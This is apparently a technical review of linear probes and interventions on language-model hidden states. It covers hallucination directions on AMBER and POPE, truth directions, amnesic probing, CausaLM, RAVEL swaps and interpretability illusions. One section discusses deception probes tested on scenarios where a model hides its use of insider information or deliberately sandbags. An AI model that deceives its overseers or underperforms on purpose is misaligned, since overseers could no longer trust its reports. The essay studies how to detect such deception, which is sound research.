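The design of AMBER also makes its object direction hard to interpret. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) annotates 1,004 images for every question type. Its existence questions ask only about absent objects, so the right answer is always "no". AOD's label for these questions therefore records only whether the model answered "yes" or "no". A direction that encoded the answer would fit the label perfectly, and an intervention that made the model always answer "no" would score 100% on them.

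Subtracting a component can have this effect because it sets every hidden state's value along the direction to zero. If the network treats zero as closer to "no" than to "yes", the model will answer "no" more often, whatever the image contains.

The weak effect on attribute questions doesn't rule out a plain push toward "no". In the original AMBER tests, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" to 51% of the attribute questions where "no" was right, and its overall accuracy on attributes was 72%, so it must have answered "yes" to about 93% of those where "yes" was right. If its preference between the two answers varies in a Gaussian way across questions, an ideal shift toward "no" would raise its accuracy to about 77%. A shift twice as large would return it to 72%, because the newly wrong answers would cancel the newly right ones. The same push could therefore help a lot on objects and hardly at all on attributes,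 even if the model had no separate directions for the two.

The best evidence for a more general effect comes from benchmarks that don't measure hallucination. Cheng and colleagues applied the POPE direction to MMMU (questions from many academic subjects), RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) and OCRBench-v2 (reading text in images). The table shows the gains in points, with those on POPE for comparison.

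| Model | POPE | MMMU | RealWorldQA | OCRBench-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

These benchmarks use different images and questions from POPE, and most of the questions require a different form of answer. A direction that only encoded "yes" versus "no" would have no obvious way to help the model choose between options A to D, and memorized photographs wouldn't help either. Cheng and colleagues therefore have good reason to think the intervention has an effect beyond POPE. They attribute these gains, like those on MMStar, to the model relying less on language habits.

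However, their AMBER result makes this explanation less convincing. A direction for objects had little effect on questions about the color or number of the same objects, so it is strange that another object direction raised Qwen's score on academic questions by more than its score on POPE. ASD and TruthPrInt also improved all of these scores, though by less. Some of the gain could come from a general effect of the intervention, such as cleaner answer formats. Running AOD with an untrained direction, as suggested earlier, would measure how much.

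### Deception probes on new scenarios

Probes for deception showed a similar failure to transfer, and there is better evidence about why. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones. The training data came from role-playing scenarios where the model could lie. After they dropped ambiguous cases, 231 responses remained, 172 of them deceptive. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each response.

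The probes were tested on three other situations. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and must report whether it used insider information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of insider information and has to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it is told to do badly on some tasks on purpose. The score is the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

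| Test data | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test situation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column were trained and tested on separate examples from the same situation. Their input was also limited to 100 *principal components* of the role-playing states, the orthogonal directions along which those states vary most. These 100 dimensions therefore contained the information needed to recognize deception in the new situations, but the role-playing probe weighted them in a way that didn't generalize to those situations.

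Yoo and Skapars next looked for a smaller set of components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer to a new situation. Their *greedy* search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on that situation, stopping when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The selected sets averaged 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. On examples held out from the search, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for Insider Trading Report and 0.832 for Sandbagging, nearly as high as for probes trained on those situations.

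Yoo and Skapars interpret this as evidence that a small transferable subspace exists. But the search uses deception labels from the new situation, so it can produce good scores even without a shared concept. Suppose each of 100 independent components separates the new classes by 0.4 standard deviations, and training on role-playing gives each component's weight a random sign. About 50 of the signs will be correct by chance. A probe that gives equal weight to 14 of the components with correct signs has an AUROC of about 0.85, and it keeps this score on held-out examples because the components also separate the classes there.

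The final selections have 13, 7 and 15 components. Only five components appear in more than one selection, and none appears in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would have about four repeated components. If the three situations shared a deception subspace, the overlap should be larger. This suggests that selection contributes to the search's success, and repeating the search with randomly relabeled role-playing data would show how much.

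Another of their methods avoids the problem because it uses no data from the new situations. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

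A probe restricted to these components reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy result. On Sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. It did better on both than a probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance. The methods scored about the same on Insider Trading Confirm, because the original probe already transferred well there.

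Even so, the components may encode something that merely accompanies deception. Several of the top-rated components contrast denying or deflecting with admitting or giving details. A trader who lies about using insider information usually denies it, so a denial direction would transfer from role-playing to insider trading even if it didn't represent deception. It would help less with sandbagging, where the lie is a bad answer. GPT-5-mini wrote that honest speakers also deny things. Truthful denials and false confessions would be a useful test of the probe because they reverse the link between denial and deception. Yoo and Skapars also acknowledge that they didn't test what the components do by removing them from the running model.

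### Is there a general truth direction?

The longest-running version of this debate is about truth. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that directions trained on one set of simple factual statements often classified other sets correctly, and argued that large language models represent truth linearly. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that existing truth probes failed on simple negations. For example, a probe that correctly classified "Paris is in France" as true could misclassify "Paris is not in France".

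Both results can hold for a network that has a general truth direction. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. The first is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The second is $+2$ if the statement mentions things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and $-2$ if it doesn't. Negation reverses the relation between them:

| Statement | Truth | Belong together | State |
|---|---|---|---|
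| Paris is in France | true | yes | $(1, 2)$ |
| Paris is in Japan | false | no | $(-1, -2)$ |
| Paris is not in France | false | yes | $(-1, 2)$ |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | no | $(1, -2)$ |

The mean difference between true and false statements is $(2, 4)$ for the two affirmative statements and $(2, -4)$ for the two negated ones. These directions are 127 degrees apart, and a probe that uses the first gets every negated statement wrong. The mean difference over all four statements is $(2, 0)$, which encodes truth exactly. So failure on negations shows that the affirmative statements were bad training data, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a common truth direction.

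Marks and Tegmark proposed an explanation of this kind and found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler identified two directions in several language models. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but true and false statements swap sides when they contain a negation. Their classifier distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

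Other researchers found much less agreement between tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was wrong. The probes worked within a dataset but transferred mainly between tasks that required similar skills. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little similarity and that training on mixtures of tasks didn't solve the problem.

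The failure after mixed training is stronger evidence than the angles. In the example above, two directions 127 degrees apart still had a common truth direction between them. Sampling error can also make directions look unrelated. With the earlier 600 noisy states in 3,600 dimensions, the estimated mean difference was about 68 degrees from the true one. Two such estimates of the same direction, made from separate samples, would be about 82 degrees apart.

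The two sides also use different labels. Marks and Tegmark asked whether a statement in the input is true, while Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues asked whether the model's own answer is right. A network could have a general representation of the truth of statements like "Paris is in France" but no general signal for its own mistakes, since an arithmetic error and a misremembered date may have nothing in common inside the model. AOD's label is also about whether the model's own answer is right, so the failures in predicting wrong answers are more relevant to it than the successes with factual statements.

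In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has some truth directions that apply broadly and others that work only in particular domains. If they are right, training on a single domain does not favor a broad direction over a narrow one that predicts the labels equally well. Adding a domain favors the broad direction only if the narrow one fails there. POPE's three sets share images and "yes" questions, so they may not differ enough to make the narrow direction fail.

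## Intervening on the direction as a test

A direction could predict a network's mistakes on every new dataset without helping to cause them, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing the hidden state along it while the network runs and observing how the output changes.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let $x$ be the hidden state for one input and $x'$ the hidden state for another. The three common interventions replace $x$ with one of the following:

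$$\begin{aligned}
\text{removal:}\quad & x - (x\cdot v)\,v\\
\text{addition:}\quad & x + \alpha v\\
\text{swap:}\quad & x - (x\cdot v)\,v + (x'\cdot v)\,v
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the experimenter chooses. For the earlier state $(10, 5, 2)$ and direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, removal gives $(4, -3, 2)$, and addition with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(13, 9, 2)$. If the second input has $x'\cdot v = -5$, the swap gives $(1, -7, 2)$.

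*Removal* tests whether the component is necessary for some behavior. If the behavior disappears, later layers depended on the component. If nothing changes, they may not have used it, or they may have had another copy. For example, if two entries of the hidden state are always equal and the output depends on the sign of their sum, removing either entry leaves the sign unchanged even though the network was using both.

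Removal sets the component to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If the component lies between 6 and 10 on ordinary inputs, zero is outside its normal range, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Replacing the component with its average avoids this problem.

*Addition* tests whether increasing the component along the direction is enough to produce the behavior. It is the usual way to steer a model, but it is weak evidence about what the direction represents. As described earlier, a direction computed from likely and unlikely tokens made LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true. A large $\alpha$ can also push the state outside its normal range.

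A *swap* inserts a value that the network itself produced, and its expected effect is specific. If the first input is about Paris, the second is about Tokyo, and $v$ encodes the continent, the model should answer "Asia" instead of "Europe". General damage to the network would rarely produce that answer. The two inputs should differ only in the concept, because a swap transfers every difference that $v$ encodes. If they also differ in tone, a direction that encodes tone could be mistaken for the concept direction.

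### Why a network may not use a readable direction

Suppose a later layer computes $u\cdot x$ for some vector $u$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ changes the result by $\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$, which is zero when $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal. If $v$ is orthogonal to every such $u$, no change along $v$ can affect the output, no matter how accurately a probe reads the concept from $v$.

A network can, for several reasons, hold information that it doesn't use for the task at hand. A language model's hidden state may contain a word's grammatical role because the model uses it for some other prediction, or because the role follows from the word itself.

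Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it. They erased the property from BERT's hidden states with INLP, the repeated projection method described earlier, then passed the altered states to the layer that predicts words and measured how the predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *Amnesic Probing* also cites earlier evidence that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

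INLP can remove many directions, and removing that many from any network may damage it. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with that of removing the same number of random directions. If erasing part of speech lowered accuracy from 90% to 60%, for instance, and random removal lowered it to 65%, only 5 of the 30 percentage points lost would be specific to part of speech.

However, random directions are a lenient control. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the squared length, so removing it changes the state by about 1/64 of its length. A learned direction may account for far more, and removing it may do more damage just because the change is larger. A stricter control would use random directions that change the state by the same amount.

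Neither control handles correlated concepts. If a gender direction also carries information about profession, removing it affects the information about both, and the experimenter will attribute the whole effect to gender.

### Removing one concept and protecting another

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, used gradient reversal to address this problem. They wanted to measure how much a concept in a text, such as a person's gender, affects a classifier built on BERT. They trained a second copy of BERT on its usual language tasks and added two predictors. One predicts gender through a gradient reversal layer, so BERT learns to hide it. The other predicts a *control concept*, such as race, with an ordinary gradient, so BERT has to preserve it. BERT's loss is then

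$$L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Next they trained a classifier for the mood of a sentence on each copy. They estimated the effect of gender by summing the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for each test sentence, then averaging these sums. If one classifier outputs $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the other $(0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$, the sum for that sentence is 0.6.

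The experiment is unusual because Feder and colleagues could measure the true effect for comparison. They generated 33,738 sentences from templates and gave each one a counterpart that differed only in gender or only in race. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterpart was "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". The true effect of gender is the average difference in the original classifier's output between the two sentences in a pair. They repeated the experiment at three levels of correlation between the concept and the mood label.

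| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP overestimated every effect. In the data where race was unrelated to mood, it estimated an effect of 0.591 when the true effect was 0.014. Anyone relying on that estimate would have concluded that a nearly unbiased classifier depended heavily on race. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP failed because it doesn't protect control concepts. That is plausible, but INLP also differs from CausaLM in leaving BERT's weights frozen. Running gradient reversal without the control concept would separate the two explanations, but the comparison with the true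 effects doesn't include such a run.

CausaLM came much closer, although its estimate was too high in five of the six cases. One likely reason is that two separately trained classifiers never agree perfectly. Their absolute differences can't cancel out, so the estimate would be above zero even for a concept with no effect.

CausaLM also estimates the effect of hiding gender, while the true effect comes from switching it. Suppose a classifier gives a mood a probability of 0.7 for Sara and 0.5 for Dan, and hiding gender gives 0.6 for both. Switching then changes the probability by 0.2, but hiding changes it by 0.1. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. This difference makes the close agreement between the estimate and the true effect harder to explain, and the agreement might not hold for other classifiers.

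New predictors using the second copy of BERT identified gender only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points. So the gradient reversal removed most of the gender information these predictors could find without destroying the control concepts.

CausaLM changes all of BERT's weights, so it measures a concept's effect without testing any particular direction. But researchers could add CausaLM's control concept to AOD by training a third predictor, without gradient reversal, to recover the model's "yes" or "no" from the residual. That predictor's loss would penalize a direction that removed the answer word along with the hallucination signal.

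### RAVEL's cause and isolation scores

The RAVEL benchmark tests directions in a frozen model by swapping parts of its hidden states. Huang and colleagues give Llama-2-7B a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the hidden state at the last token of "Tokyo". They then give it "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of the hidden state at "Paris" with the same part from "Tokyo". If that part encodes the continent, the model should answer "Asia". They make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

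The *cause score* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the second entity's value. The *isolation score* is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

Replacing the whole hidden state should change the target attribute but also the others, so it scores well on cause and badly on isolation. An intervention that does nothing scores near 0% on cause and near 100% on isolation. Its combined score is about 50%, so 50% is a better baseline than zero for comparing methods. One tested method, which selects individual entries of the hidden state, came very close to doing nothing. For the birth years of Nobel laureates, it scored 0.3% on cause and 98.6% on isolation.

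Huang and colleagues compared an adversarial linear probe with *distributed alignment search* (DAS). The adversarial probe swaps along the subspace that R-LACE's game removes. DAS trains the subspace by adjusting its directions until swapping along them makes the model output the second entity's value. A multi-task version also penalizes changes to the other attributes. All three methods could use from 32 to 2,048 directions out of 4,096.

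| Method | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation | All entities: combined, new entities | All entities: combined, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | – | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 46.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 73.0% | 51.3% | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1% | 89.8% | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The adversarial probe's combined scores are about the same as with no intervention. On cities, it changed the target attribute almost half the time but disturbed the other attributes just as often. DAS was much better at changing the target but equally bad at isolating it. The multi-task version of DAS was somewhat less effective at changing the target but far better at isolating it.

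The results for continents show the difference between a readable subspace and one that the network uses. An ordinary linear probe identified the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy, yet swapping along the adversarial probe's subspace changed the continent in only 21% of cases, compared with 86% for DAS. The model evidently had the information and used it, but mostly outside the subspace the adversarial probe found. Part of the gap may arise because Huang and colleagues chose the number of directions with the best combined score, which can favor a small subspace that changes little. They also measured the 96% at an earlier layer than the one where they made the swaps.

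Nobel laureates were the only type of entity where the adversarial probe beat DAS. For the gender of unseen laureates, the probe scored 71% on cause and 95% on isolation, while DAS scored 78% and 81%. This is encouraging for AOD, whose label also has two values, but the probe did badly on another two-valued attribute, whether an object is hard or soft. Both methods changed the texture in 47.5% of cases, but the probe scored 59% on isolation and DAS scored 92%.

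DAS had an advantage in this comparison because its training used the same operation as the test. The adversarial probe learned only from labels, as does AOD. AOD's loss does not depend on what the model outputs after a change along $v$.

Intervening on a direction for country also changed language, and intervening on a direction for latitude also changed longitude, with all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried. The model may not store these pairs of attributes separately. If so, no method could get a perfect score on them, so a failure on RAVEL can be due to the model as well as the method.

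*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, includes RAVEL among its tasks for locating variables in language models, and DAS performed best there too. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, did no better than individual entries of the hidden state.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Training a direction on swaps introduces a new source of error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

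A hidden state with two numbers is enough to show how. The first number is $s$, which is $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second number, $b$, is zero for every normal input, although later layers would respond to it. The concept reaches the output by some other route, and the output is

$$s + 3b.$$

Take an input with the concept, whose state is $(1, 0)$, and one without it, whose state is $(-1, 0)$. A swap along the first number gives $(-1, 0)$ and has no effect, because later layers ignore that number. A swap along the second number has no effect either, because it is zero in both states. But a swap along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives

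$$(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The output changes from $1$ to $1 - 3 = -2$, as if the concept were absent. The information about the concept comes from the first number and reaches the output through the second. The direction therefore passes the swap test even though the network never uses it.

Removal can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along this $v$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, which changes the output from $1$ to $-0.5$. The experimenter would conclude that the component was necessary, but the removal set the second coordinate, which is normally zero, to $-0.5$.

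In this example, removing the component along $v$ leaves the residual $(s/2, -s/2)$, from which an adversary can still read the concept perfectly. Only removal along $(1, 0)$ leaves an uninformative residual, but swapping along that direction has no effect. Gradient reversal would therefore select the inert direction $(1, 0)$, while training on swaps would select the misleading direction $v$. Both tests are worth running because no direction in this example passes both.

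Another check is to split $v$ into the part that doesn't affect later layers and the part that does, then swap along each separately. If swapping along the second part alone works, the network's normal activity already varies along it. In the example, neither swap works alone.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this standard is too strict. They showed that the definition of an illusion that Makelov and colleagues used can also cover explanations of a network that both sides would accept as reasonable. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

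The two-number example holds however that dispute ends. It proves that a swap can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. Experiments would have to measure how often trained networks contain such pathways, and the answer may vary with the layer and with how many directions the search can combine.

### What AOD's gains show about its direction

AOD's single-pass version is a removal experiment. Its gains on POPE show that the component along $v$, or the change made by removing it, affects the models' answers, but not what the component represents.

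AOD's formulas give the same shrunken and doubled states for $v$ and $-v$, so the classifier and the adversary also receive the same inputs for either sign during training. AOD's training and its gains therefore cannot show whether $v$ or $-v$ points toward hallucination.

The ambiguity matters because shrinking a component can move wrong answers toward right ones or right answers toward wrong ones. Suppose $z\cdot v$ averages 8 for wrong answers and 2 for right ones. Halving it moves the wrong answers' average to 4, closer to that of the right ones. If the averages are swapped, halving moves the right answers closer to the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues would call the result the factual state in both cases. The accuracy gain makes the first case more likely, but only if the component works through its average value.

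Shrinking the component makes the most sense if its size measures an amount, such as how much the model relies on language habits, and is near zero for well-grounded answers. If so, the absolute value of $z\cdot v$ should be larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Anyone with the stored hidden states could check this without running the model again.

The best values of $\gamma$ went up to 2, which fits poorly with the alternative, in which right answers lie on one side of zero and wrong answers on the other. Setting $\gamma = 2$ reverses the component's sign, so it would swap the two sides. This argument is tentative because the paper's main text also describes $\gamma$ as scaled by the average size of the components, in which case $\gamma = 2$ might not be an exact reversal.

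Researchers could test the sign of $v$ by adding a fixed multiple of it to $z$, giving $z + \alpha v$, then subtracting the same amount, giving $z - \alpha v$, and counting the hallucinations in each case. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ swaps the two results, so a difference between them would show which sign increases hallucination. If both changes increased hallucination, or both reduced it, neither sign would correspond to hallucination in any simple sense.

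Another obstacle is the lack of results for other directions under the same decoding. A direction trained on shuffled labels would be a useful control, in addition to the random and mean-difference directions already suggested. Each control should use the same layer as AOD, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ tuned as carefully.

| Direction in place of $v$ | What a similar gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random | Disturbing the state and contrasting the outputs is enough |
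| AOD trained on shuffled labels | The training finds influential directions whatever the labels are |
| Mean difference | The labels matter, but the adversary adds little |

The random direction needs the same care as in amnesic probing, because the component of Qwen's hidden state along it is only about 1/60 of the state's length. Removing or doubling such a small component would probably do nothing, so AOD's direction would have a larger effect even if its meaning were irrelevant. The control should therefore use a larger $\gamma$, chosen so that the average change has the same length as AOD's.

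A direction trained on shuffled labels is a more demanding control than a random direction because the rest of the training procedure stays the same. It would go through the same number of updates with the same networks, and any tendency of the training to favor directions with large components would affect it too. The test would need several random and several shuffled directions, since a single one could help or hurt by chance.

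Swaps could then test what the direction encodes. Hallucination is hard to vary on its own because it depends on how the answer relates to the image, but two kinds of pairs would separate it from the answer word.

One test uses pairs of images: a photograph with a chair and a copy with the chair edited out. Researchers ask the model whether there is a chair and keep the pairs where it answers correctly for both images. Neither answer is a hallucination, so swapping the component along a hallucination direction between the two images' activations should not change either answer. If the swap changes "yes" to "no", the direction encodes the answer or the presence of the object.

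In the other test, the model answers "yes" twice, correctly saying that an image contains a table and wrongly saying that it contains a chair. If the direction encodes hallucination in a form that the model uses, replacing the wrong answer's component along it with the correct answer's should change the wrong answer to "no". A direction that encodes only the answer word would have nearly the same component in both states, so the swap would leave the wrong "yes" unchanged.
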